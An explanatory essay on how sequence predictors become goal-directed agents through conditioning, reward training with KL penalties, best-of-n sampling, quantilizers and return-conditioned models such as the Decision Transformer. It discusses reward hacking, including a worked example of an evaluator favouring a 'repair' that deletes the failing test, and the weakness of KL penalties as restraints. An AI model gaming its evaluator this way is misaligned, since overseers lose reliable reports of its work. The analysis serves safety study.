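# Turning sequence predictors into goal-directed agents by conditioning and planning

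## What separates a predictor from an agent

A sequence predictor is a model that gives a probability to each possible next item of a sequence, given the items so far. The items can be words, chess moves or hourly temperatures. An agent chooses actions for their consequences. Most of the AI agents that companies now sell are built around a predictor, a language model that first learned to predict the next piece of text. Its developers then trained it further, surrounded it with other software, or both, until it could repair a program or book a flight.

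To turn a predictor into an agent, a builder can query it for what tends to happen in sequences that end well, use it to forecast the results of candidate actions, search its outputs for good ones, or run it in a loop with tools. People disagree about how much these steps add. Some researchers hope to build a powerful predictor that is safe to own, which might be possible if the steps add a lot. But the distinction between predictors and agents offers little protection if they add hardly anything.

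### Prediction and sampling

In an invented example, a woman writes three entries in a diary every morning: the weather, whether she took an umbrella, and whether she arrived at work dry. A predictor of this diary can be as simple as a table.

| Entries so far | Possible next entries |
|---|---|
| rain | umbrella 0.9, no umbrella 0.1 |
| sun | umbrella 0.2, no umbrella 0.8 |
| rain, umbrella | dry 0.95, wet 0.05 |
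| rain, no umbrella | dry 0.1, wet 0.9 |

Multiplying the probabilities in the table gives the probability of a longer sequence. After rain, the continuation "umbrella, dry" has probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Fitting the table means choosing the numbers that make the recorded diary most probable. If she took the umbrella on 90 of 100 rainy mornings, the log-probability of those entries is 90 log *q* + 10 log(1 − *q*), where *q* is the table's probability that she takes the umbrella when it rains. This is greatest at *q* = 0.9, the frequency in the diary. A language model replaces the table with a neural network, because almost every long stretch of text is new and no table could have a row for it. Its items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

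To generate a diary from a table of probabilities, a program draws the next entry at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it, looks up the row for the longer sequence and draws again. This is called sampling. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, remark in a footnote that a language model as such outputs only probabilities over next tokens, and that sampling is extra machinery. The addition is small, but whoever writes the program must decide how it picks entries. If the diarist took an umbrella on nine rainy mornings in ten, drawing in proportion reproduces that rate, while always taking the most probable entry produces an umbrella every time it rains.

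### Decisions, and copies of decisions

The standard description of an agent's problem has more parts. In the version that Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out, the world at time *t* is in a state *s*ₜ, the agent receives an observation and takes an action *a*ₜ, and the next state follows with a probability that depends on the present state and the action. Each step earns a reward *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), a number that measures progress on the task. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation, or more generally given the history *h*ₜ of observations and actions so far. The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

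max over π of E[ *r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + *r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + … + *r*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁) ], where the last *t* is the length of the episode.

In the diary example, the state is the weather and the action is to take the umbrella or leave it. A plausible reward is 1 for arriving dry, minus 0.3 for the nuisance of carrying the umbrella.

The first two rows of the table give the probability of each action in each situation, so they are already a policy. If the table controls a robot that packs her bag, the bag will contain an umbrella on most rainy mornings. This is called behaviour cloning. Zhu writes its objective as the sum of log π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) over the demonstrated actions, which training maximizes. The sum with 90 and 10 above is a small instance of it. The formula doesn't include reward. The robot keeps her dry because she wanted to be dry when she wrote the diary, and it has no goal beyond hers.

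The weaknesses of cloning follow from this. If the diary combines entries from two people, one who always carries an umbrella and one who never does, the clone will carry one about half the time, which neither of them did. Its performance depends on the quality of the demonstrations, since the objective gives it no way to improve on them. Its mistakes also tend to accumulate, because one odd action can put it in a situation that the demonstrations hardly cover, where its next prediction is likely to be worse.

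To build a system that takes the umbrella *because* it keeps people dry, a builder has to supply a channel through which predicted actions become real ones, a criterion of success, and a mechanism by which the criterion affects the choice. The mechanism is the easiest to overlook. The robot could have an arm and log its return every evening, but it would still be a copyist if the log never affected its choice. One such mechanism uses the lower rows of the table. On a rainy morning, a program could compare 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65 for taking the umbrella with 0.1 for leaving it, and choose the action with the higher value. This is a toy case of planning with a world model, a predictor of what will be observed after a given action. Another mechanism is to treat success as evidence and infer which action was probably taken on the mornings that went well.

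### Two tests of agency

LawZero, where Yoshua Bengio and others are trying to build a powerful predictor without goals, breaks agency into three properties that each come in degrees (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *The Scientist AI*). Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to favour one outcome over another, all else being equal. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three.

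They classify a chess engine as goal-directed, because it prefers winning to losing, and they also classify a language model. For the other entries below, we apply their definitions ourselves.

| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | one switch | favours one temperature over the rest | almost none |
| Weather model | displays a forecast | none, if trained only for accuracy | considerable, in one field |
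| Predictor of human chess moves | proposes a move | none as a predictor | considerable, in one game |
| Language model in a loop with tools | whatever the tools allow | comes from the goal in its instructions | broad |

Having a "preference" requires very little here. Fornasiere and colleagues say that an ordinarily trained classifier has no preference, but that doubling the weight on one of its classes during training gives it one. By that standard, a weather model would be slightly goal-directed if its training penalised missed storms twice as heavily as false alarms. The thermostat would be too, and only its lack of intelligence and affordances keeps it from counting as much of an agent.

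*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment to tell whether a system is an agent. The experimenter changes what the system's actions do and lets the system find out. If it then adopts a different policy, it is an agent. The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. The mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left. If the cheese is moved so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe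 were wider.

The formal version adds a control in which the experimenter also cuts the link between the action and everything downstream of it. The adaptation must then disappear. If it persists, the system was responding to the change for some reason other than its effect on the action's consequences.

The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent.

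The weather model is harder to classify. It does not adapt to anything by itself. If it is retrained after the climate changes, its forecasts will change, but they would change in the same way if nobody acted on them, so the control rules this out as agency. The answer changes if the analysis includes the training score. Kenton and colleagues discuss a reinforcement learning system (one trained by reward) with a "critic", a component that learns to predict reward. Their method classifies the critic as an agent whose utility is the accuracy of its predictions. By the same reasoning, a weather model plus its training process is an agent pursuing a good score. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the modeller includes. This is a large concession, but it does little harm here because forecasting well is the only way to score well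 as long as forecasts cannot affect the weather.

A predictor of human chess moves also fails the test on its own. Suppose the rules change so that the player who is checkmated wins. The predictor will keep proposing the moves that people made under the old rules. People told of the new rules would play differently, and a predictor trained on their new games would follow them. The predictor and its human sources therefore pass the test together, but the humans do all the adapting, as one would expect when the predictor is a clone of their play.

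A language model running in a loop can receive news of a change in the world as text. Its weights stay frozen, but its next action depends on everything in its context, including a message that a tool now works differently. Kenton and colleagues note that one can tell a human about such a change in plain language, and the same is true of the model. Whether to call the result a new policy or the old policy applied to a new history is partly a choice of description. In practice, it matters more whether the behaviour changes in the right direction.

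There is some evidence that a language model agent changes its behaviour when the effects of its actions change, though imperfectly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in small grid mazes, which it moved through one step at a time with the whole maze in view. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model collected the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, it collected the key in 17% of runs. This was not the causal test, but the result fits it well, because the model's behaviour changed when the key's effect did. The result from a third maze fits less well. The model had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, where indifference would give roughly half.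 It also reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without the key (71.4% against 75.5%). So the model collected keys partly for their effects and partly because they were keys, the sort of object that people in stories and games pick up. GPT-OSS-20B had also had a good deal of training beyond text prediction, so these results don't show what a base model, one trained only to predict text, would do in the same loop.

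### Where the tests disagree

A chess network trained by reinforcement learning can choose its moves without searching ahead. Fornasiere and colleagues would call such a network goal-directed because it favours winning. But Kenton and colleagues hold that a learned policy, once frozen, is generally not an agent because it no longer adapts when its actions have different effects. If the rules were reversed so that checkmate lost the game, the network would still deliver checkmate. Kenton and colleagues would count only the training process and the network together as an agent.

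Both verdicts seem partly right. Training selected the network's moves for their consequences, and the end of training would not reassure an opponent. But the goal no longer affects the network's choices, so its competence should break down where conditions stop resembling its training. Failing the causal test is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe in familiar conditions. Kenton and colleagues themselves say that the relevant notion of agency often includes the process that created the system.

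Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such test can be objective. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, since each answer predicts much the same behaviour in a small maze. If the cheese is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, wandering at random works as well as pursuit. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits a system. This counts against asking what a system's goal is in the abstract. It seems less damaging to the narrower question of whether the system's choices depend on a *particular* outcome that the experimenter has named and can vary. Goal-directedness in that sense, the degree to which choices depend on which outcomes they bring about, is what a builder adds to a predictor. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) raises a more practical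 difficulty, which is that earlier measures, including the one from Kenton's group, do not separate goal-directedness from capability. A system may fail to adapt because it isn't pursuing the outcome, or just because it hasn't worked out what changed.

### Two claims about predictors

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a predictor without goals is safe because intelligence alone gives it no reason to push the world in any direction. They compare such a system to the laws of physics, which pull an apple down whether or not someone is asleep under the tree.

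The second claim is that anyone can turn a predictor into an agent with a small addition. Much of the support for it comes from the same researchers. Their earlier paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), grants that a user could turn their proposed non-agentic system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and having a program carry out the answers. The paper makes much the same point about a language model trained only to predict text, since writing a goal into the input makes the output a sample of what a person with that goal would presumably have written.

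Both claims could be true. A predictor might be harmless on its own and need only a short program to become an agent, in which case its safety would depend mostly on who could query it. But the second claim is easy to overstate. In the umbrella example, the added layer only compared two numbers, 0.65 and 0.1. This worked only because the lower rows of the table, which record mornings when the woman chose for her own reasons, were also accurate for mornings when a robot chose for her.

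## Conditioning on success

The woman in the diary example took an umbrella on 90% of rainy mornings, but on about 99% of the rainy mornings when she arrived dry. On a rainy morning, "umbrella, dry" has probability 0.855 and "no umbrella, dry" has probability 0.01, so the share is 0.855 / 0.865. A robot that packs her bag by copying all the rainy mornings will leave the umbrella behind on one rainy day in ten. If it copies only those when she arrived dry, and nothing else about it changes, it will leave the umbrella behind on about one in 87.

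This is conditioning, which means restricting a probability distribution to the cases in which some event holds. The general formula comes from writing the probability of "this action, then success" in two ways:

p(action | situation) × p(success | situation, action) = p(success | situation) × p(action | situation, success)

Dividing both sides by p(success | situation) gives Bayes' rule for actions:

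p(action | situation, success) = p(action | situation) × p(success | situation, action) / p(success | situation)

The left side is a new policy, formed by multiplying each action's probability under the old policy by that action's success rate divided by the average success rate. A predictor of both actions and outcomes already provides every term on the right side. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rule for conditioning on an exact return. A network can also learn the left side directly, as return-conditioned sequence models do.

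### Three ways to fix a program

Suppose a predictor has learned how programmers deal with a certain kind of fault. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Base probability | Success rate | Product | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the symptom | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.625 |
| Undo the latest change | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.3125 |
| Trace the cause | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.0625 |
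| Total | 1 | | 0.144 | 1 |

The programmers succeed 14.4% of the time. A system that draws its plan from the last column succeeds with probability 0.625 × 0.1 + 0.3125 × 0.5 + 0.0625 × 0.9 = 0.275, nearly twice as often. But a maximiser, which takes the plan with the highest success rate, would always trace the cause, and would succeed 90% of the time.

Conditioning does so much worse because it infers which plan probably produced a past success, and most past successes came from patching the symptom. That plan usually fails, but programmers try it so often that it accounts for 62.5% of the repairs that worked. Conditioning makes tracing the cause 6.25 times as likely, but this only raises its probability from 1% to 6.25%. Conditioning can't multiply any plan's probability by more than 1/0.144, or about 6.9, which is the factor for a plan that always works.

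The relative improvement here is (0.275 − 0.144) / 0.144 = 0.91. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves that in a one-step choice like this one, the relative improvement always equals two other quantities. The first is the variance of the success rates under the base policy, divided by the square of their mean. The second is the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the old, which is the squared relative change in each action's probability, averaged over the base policy. So conditioning helps to the extent that the base policy varies its actions and those actions differ in success rate, and it does nothing for a base policy that always acts the same way.

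Russo's example of failure is a slot machine whose two arms pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. A base policy that pulls each arm half the time wins at a rate of 0.5. After conditioning on a win, the policy pulls the arms with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and its win rate rises to 0.50005, 1% of the way to the better arm's rate. Someone with enough data could identify the better arm and always pull it. But Russo proves that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate, and when it fails, it hardly changes the policy, which a builder can measure without new trials.

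### Reward as evidence

The formula needs an outcome that either happens or doesn't, whereas an agent's problem usually comes with graded rewards. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, closes the gap with an invented event. Each step *t* gets a variable *O*ₜ, which equals 1 if the step was "optimal", and

p(*O*ₜ = 1 | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = exp(*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)).

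For this to be a probability the rewards must be zero or negative, but a designer can always arrange that by subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them. The probability that every step was optimal is the product of these terms, so the rewards add up in the exponent:

p(trajectory | every step optimal) ∝ p(trajectory) × exp(sum of rewards),

where a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, and ∝ means "proportional to". If there is no chance in the world and no action is more likely than another beforehand, the most probable trajectory is the one with the highest return, and finding it is the same problem as planning. To get a policy, a program works backwards from the last step and computes, for every state and action, the probability that everything from there on is optimal. The policy follows by Bayes' rule, with "optimal from here on" in the place of success.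 Levine also allows the designer to divide the rewards by a temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, the policy approaches the maximiser's.

This approach, known as control as inference, can favor bad gambles when outcomes are random. For example, one action might earn −1 for certain, while a gamble earns 0 or −10 with equal probability. An outcome counts as "optimal" with probability exp(reward), which is 0.37 for the certain action. The gamble averages 0.50, because a reward of 0 has probability 1 and a reward of −10 has probability near 0. If the two actions were equally likely to begin with, conditioning picks the gamble 58% of the time, although its average reward is −5. Levine attributes this to conditioning on the world's chance events as well as the actions, as if the agent could influence its own luck. He proposes holding the world's probabilities fixed and adapting only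 the policy. The weights are then exp(−1) and exp(−5), and the agent picks the gamble 2% of the time.

The exponential is also part of the cause. Russo describes another way to turn a return into an event, by rescaling it to between 0 and 1 and using the result as the probability of success. Conditioning on that event does raise the expected return. In the example, the success probabilities become 0.9 for the sure thing and 0.5 for the gamble, so conditioning favours the sure thing by 64% to 36%.

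### Reward training with a penalty

Developers often train a language model on rewards while penalising it for moving away from the base model. The objective, for a policy π that produces whole texts *x*, is

*J*(π) = E[*r*(*x*)] − β KL(π, π₀).

Here π₀ is the base model, and KL(π, π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)) over texts drawn from π. It is zero if the two models agree and grows as π favours texts that the base model finds improbable. The number β sets the price of divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy is

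π\*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r*(*x*) = β log π\*(*x*) − β log π₀(*x*) + β log *Z*. Substituting this into the objective leaves *J*(π) = β log *Z* − β KL(π, π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same identity to simulate reward training for agents that a user can only query.

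The optimum has the form of Levine's posterior, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The three-plan table is a special case. If the reward for a plan is the logarithm of its success rate and β = 1, then exp(*r*/β) is the success rate, and the optimum is the conditioned policy in the last column. With β = ½, the success rates are squared, as they would be by conditioning twice, and the system succeeds 49% of the time. As β shrinks further, the policy approaches the maximiser's. (Repeated conditioning does this too, and *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that it converges to an optimal policy on a broad class of problems.) A conditioned predictor and a reward maximiser therefore lie on one scale, with β determining the position, which makes it hard to draw a principled line between a predictor that someone has conditioned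 and a model that someone has trained to get reward.

Korbak and colleagues point out that removing the penalty causes a problem even if the reward is perfect, because the optimal model then puts all its probability on the single best text, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and cite work on translation, summarisation and code generation in which reward training made a model's outputs less fluent and more repetitive.

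Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. That may be too strong, because the identity describes the optimum of training, and real training can stop well short of it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) interprets reward training in the same way but notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping early at the same divergence. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account doesn't explain why reward grows roughly in line with the square root of the divergence during training. The identity is therefore a good guide to what the objective favours, but a weaker guide to what a particular training run has produced.

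### Drawing samples and testing them

A builder can also condition a predictor without training anything. In rejection sampling, a program draws outputs until one passes a test. Outputs that pass follow the conditional distribution exactly. This takes 1/P(success) draws on average, which is about 7 for the repair example and a million for a task that the predictor gets right once in a million attempts.

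The success rate depends heavily on whether the program can test a plan before acting on it. Suppose it can apply each sampled repair to a copy of the faulty software and run a reliable test. It then keeps sampling until a copy works and installs that copy, so it succeeds every time instead of 27.5% of the time. The lower figure applies to a system that learns which plans tended to succeed and then has to act on one without testing it first. As Russo points out, such a system can reproduce the successful choices but not the luck that went with them. Testing first suits text, because appending a word is deterministic and a proof that passed the checker once will pass again. It doesn't suit walking to work on a rainy morning, because nobody can make the walk five times and keep the dry attempt. If the program has only a forecast of each plan's success rate, it can accept a plan with that probability,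 which reproduces the last column of the table and its 27.5%.

In best-of-*n* sampling, the program instead draws a fixed number of outputs, *n*, scores them with an evaluator and keeps the one with the highest score. If the evaluator scores each output by its success rate, best-of-7 picks "trace the cause" with probability 1 − 0.99⁷ = 0.068, "undo" with probability 0.454 and "patch" with probability 0.478. It succeeds 33.6% of the time, somewhat more often than conditioning, with about as many draws as rejection sampling needs. With 100 draws, it succeeds 75% of the time.

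Many papers state that the divergence of best-of-*n* from the base model equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. For the three plans and *n* = 10, the formula gives 1.40 and the true figure is 0.90. The formula is accurate when the *n* draws are unlikely to include the same output twice, as is common for long texts. The paper also shows that the best of *n* draws beats a fresh draw from the base model at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time. Nine draws can already win 90% of comparisons, so most of the gain in this measure comes from the first few draws.

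Larger values of *n* also give a flawed evaluator more chances to pick something bad. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the problem by a threshold beyond which the true reward falls while the evaluator's score and the divergence keep rising. Suppose that one time in a thousand, programmers "repair" a program by deleting the test it fails, and the evaluator gives this its highest score. Best-of-10 picks it 1% of the time and best-of-1,000 picks it 63% of the time. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that this kind of failure occurs for large *n* when the evaluator is imperfect, and offers an alternative based on rejection sampling that does not get worse with more draws. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure performance by win rate, which they consider closer to how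 developers train and test evaluators. They find that best-of-*n* is still vulnerable to the problem, and propose a simple variant that provably removes it.

### A bound on harm

Conditioning is weak, but the same weakness limits the damage it can do. Let harm be any event that the builder wants to avoid. Since "harm and success" is a part of "harm",

P(harm | success) = P(harm and success) / P(success) ≤ P(harm) / P(success).

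If the base predictor causes harm once in a million attempted repairs and succeeds 14.4% of the time, conditioning on success raises the rate of harm to at most 7 in a million. This bound holds whatever causes the harm, and even if the definition of success is bad. If deleting the failing test counts as success, conditioning makes it at most 1/P(success) times as common as before, where P(success) includes the fake repairs. Similarly, best-of-*n* raises the rate of harm to at most *n* times the base rate, because the chosen output can be harmful only if at least one of the *n* draws was.

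Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, built an agent called a quantilizer around such a limit. It ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of a base distribution, such as the actions that a person might take. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work, the expected cost of using a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. In effect, a quantilizer conditions on the action being in the top *q*, which has probability *q* by construction.

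| Rule for choosing | Patch | Undo | Trace | Success rate | Largest possible increase for any plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base predictor | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.144 | none |
| Conditioned on success | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 | 0.275 | 6.9 times |
| Best of 7 | 0.478 | 0.454 | 0.068 | 0.336 | 7 times |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.144 | 0.306 | 0.625 | 0.069 | 0.406 | 6.9 times |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 10 times |
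| Maximiser | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | no limit |

Under the same limit, the quantilizer succeeds 40.6% of the time and conditioning 27.5%. This fits Taylor's result that no other strategy does better than the quantilizer under a limit of this kind. But the quantilizer requires a ranking of the plans, while conditioning requires only a record of what happened.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) works out when the guarantee for quantilizers holds. He splits an action's true value into the reward that the designer wrote down and a remainder that the designer left out. If the remainder can only be a loss, and the base distribution's average loss is at most *k*, the quantilizer's average loss is at most *k*/*q*. If the remainder can also be a gain without limit, the guarantee no longer holds. Some ordinary human actions might do great harm that the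 written reward omits while others do equally great good, and a quantilizer could select the harmful ones. Carey also trained quantilizers on human play in three simple control tasks with misleading scores. In all three, they beat reinforcement learning agents, which exploited the scores. They clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, and only at the strictest setting, so the experiments give modest support for quantilization at best.

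A bound of this kind is only as accurate as its estimate of P(harm). A tester who sees no harm in a thousand draws can't rule out a rate of one in a thousand, and needs about three million clean draws to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions give harmful answers to many queries if the tester samples often enough, even without trying to trick them. The paper combines model steering with classical methods for rare events to make such estimates with less computation. Even a bound of 7 in a million allows up to 7,000 harmful outputs in a billion queries.

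The limit also holds only for a single draw from the conditioned distribution. An agent that repeats the conditioning after every chance event can exceed it, because bad luck may make success improbable, and conditioning at that point multiplies the odds of a rare action again. MIRI likewise reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

Penalising divergence, as in reward training, is a looser restraint than a limit on ratios. A policy that always takes an action to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only log 1,000,000, or about 13.8, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for that. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that if the base model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person, the penalty does not reliably control an advanced agent. Such a predictor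 must give some probability to things the person would never do, because it hasn't seen enough to exclude them. Their experiment on a language model suggests that the problem matters in practice, though they say that current systems are too weak to show it in full. This extra probability also weakens the bound on harm, since P(harm) is the predictor's probability and may be far higher than the person's.

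*Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that nobody has said where a trusted base distribution would come from, and that adjusting *q* seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. Designers would be most tempted to adjust it for tasks that the base predictor almost never completes. If P(success) and P(harm) are both one in a million, the bound is 1, which permits harm every time. The bound protects people only when harm is much rarer than success in the base predictor. That may well be true for routine repairs, but there is little reason to expect it for a feat that no programmer in the data has achieved.

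## Return-conditioned sequence models

A return-conditioned sequence model keeps all recorded episodes and labels each with the return it earned, whereas conditioning on success sorts them into good and bad. The model learns to predict the next action from the situation and the label. To get a good result, a user enters a high return as the label. This method requires a record of actions and rewards, but no search and no training beyond learning to predict actions.

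### Upside-down reinforcement learning

A conventional reinforcement learning system predicts rewards and uses the predictions to choose actions. Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019) instead proposes making the desired reward an input and the action the output. The training examples come from pairs of moments in the agent's own history. The action the agent took at the first moment is an example of how to obey the command "get this much reward in this much time", where the amounts are the reward it received and the time that passed between the two moments. A trial of 1,000 steps yields about half a million such examples. After training, a user can issue a command that no past episode fulfilled, such as twice the highest return so far, and hope that the network extrapolates.

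*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with a tiny world. In the starting state, action 1 earns 2 points and leads to a second state, where the only available action loses 1 point and ends the episode. Action 2 earns 1 point and ends the episode. The command "earn 1 point in one step" therefore calls for action 2, and "earn 1 point in two steps" calls for action 1. A program can work this out by counting. It finds the recorded stretches that start in the current state and match the command, then computes the share that began with each action. In a larger world hardly any stretch matches exactly, so a neural network has to generalise from similar ones. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control* (2024) allows a random forest, a collection of decision trees, in place of the network.

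Their agent starts with random actions, keeps its best episodes, trains on them, and then attempts returns between the average of those episodes and one standard deviation above it. It learned to land a simulated spacecraft about as well as one standard method and less well than another. It clearly beat both in a task based on the game Doom, but learned to balance a double pendulum much more slowly than they did. For one trained lander, the correlation between requested and achieved returns was about 0.98, although some agents failed to produce very low returns when asked to.

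Getting a network to use the command at all was harder than it sounds. When Srivastava and colleagues appended the command to the state, results varied widely between runs. They had to build networks in which the command multiplies other signals, which makes it difficult to ignore. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) independently arrived at a similar design. Networks presumably neglect the command because the state alone often predicts the recorded action quite well, so a network can achieve a low loss while making little use of the command.

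Kumar and colleagues also show where the improvement comes from. They look for the policy with the highest expected return that stays within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the behaviour policy, the policy that produced the data. As with the penalised objective in the previous section, the solution multiplies the probability of each trajectory by exp(*Z*/β), where *Z* is its return. The probability of a trajectory and its return is the probability of the return times the probability of the trajectory given that return. The exponential depends only on *Z*, so it affects only the first factor:

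p\*(*Z*) ∝ p(*Z*) exp(*Z*/β) and p\*(trajectory | *Z*) = p(trajectory | *Z*).

The predictor of trajectories given returns therefore still matches the data, and all of the improvement comes from requesting higher returns. This adds about as little as possible to a predictor to make it an agent. In practice, a network that sees only the state and the requested return can't reproduce the whole distribution of trajectories, because it doesn't control chance events in the environment. Kumar and colleagues reported "a significant gap" between their method and the best reinforcement learning methods of the time.

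### The Decision Transformer, step by step

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied the same idea with the transformer, the type of network behind language models. Suppose that the umbrella robot's episodes last three mornings, with the earlier rewards of 1 for arriving dry and minus 0.3 for carrying the umbrella. One recorded episode might look like this:

| Morning | Return-to-go | State | Action | Reward |
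|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | rain | umbrella | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.7 | sun | no umbrella | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | rain | umbrella | 0.7 |

The return-to-go is the sum of the rewards still to come, which a program fills in once the episode is over. The model reads the episode as a single sequence: 2.4, rain, umbrella, 1.7, sun, no umbrella, 0.7, rain, umbrella. The return-to-go has to precede the action it is meant to influence because the transformer predicts each action only from earlier items.

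A learned layer for each kind of item turns returns, states and actions into vectors of equal length, and the model adds a further vector that encodes the time step. The transformer then processes the sequence and predicts an action at the position of each state. For actions from a fixed list, training minimises

loss = −Σ log π(*a*ₜ | recent returns-to-go, states and actions, up to the return-to-go and state at *t*).

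If the model gives "umbrella" a probability of 0.8 on the first morning, that morning adds −log 0.8 = 0.22 to the loss. For continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, the loss is the squared error. This is behaviour cloning with one extra input per step. Chen and colleagues found no benefit in training the model to predict states and returns as well, so the standard version predicts only actions. (The Trajectory Transformer, from the same year, predicts all three and uses them for planning.)

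The context window is the number of recent steps, *K*, that the model receives as input. With *K* = 2, the model would choose the third morning's action from "1.7, sun, no umbrella, 0.7, rain". Chen and colleagues used 20 steps for simulated walking robots, 50 for the Atari game Pong and 30 for the other Atari games. Performance in some games depends heavily on the window. With *K* = 1, the score in Pong fell from 106.1 to 2.5, even though each state already included several video frames. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer history helps the model identify which of the many policies in the data produced the actions.

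A user runs the robot by requesting a return of 2.4 over the three mornings. It rains on the first, the model picks the umbrella, and the owner arrives dry. The program subtracts the reward of 0.7, which leaves a request for 1.7. It rains again on the second morning, and the wind soaks her despite the umbrella. The reward is −0.3, so the request rises to 2.0. One morning can earn at most 1, so no recorded episode has a return-to-go of 2.0 with one morning left. The model still outputs an action, but the choice depends on how the network extrapolates. Srivastava and colleagues had a similar problem with their lander, where penalties could raise the request above anything achievable. They capped the request at an estimate of the highest possible return, but that would not help here because a full three-morning episode can earn 3.

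### The original experiments

The main rival of the Decision Transformer was conservative Q-learning (CQL), a value-based method. Value-based methods learn *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s*, by fitting it to the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The agent then takes the action with the highest *Q*. When the training data is a fixed set of recordings, *Q* may be much too high for actions that nobody tried, and the agent tends to pick those overestimated actions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that CQL counters this by lowering the values of actions outside the data.

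Chen and colleagues compared the two methods and plain behaviour cloning on three kinds of task. In four Atari games, the models learned from 500,000 recorded steps, 1% of those another agent had gathered during training. In the Gym tasks, which simulate walking robots, the data came from mediocre policies, from an agent's training, or from a mixture of mediocre and expert policies. In Key-to-Door, an agent must pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty second room and reach a door in the third. It earns a reward only when it reaches the door with the key.

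| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
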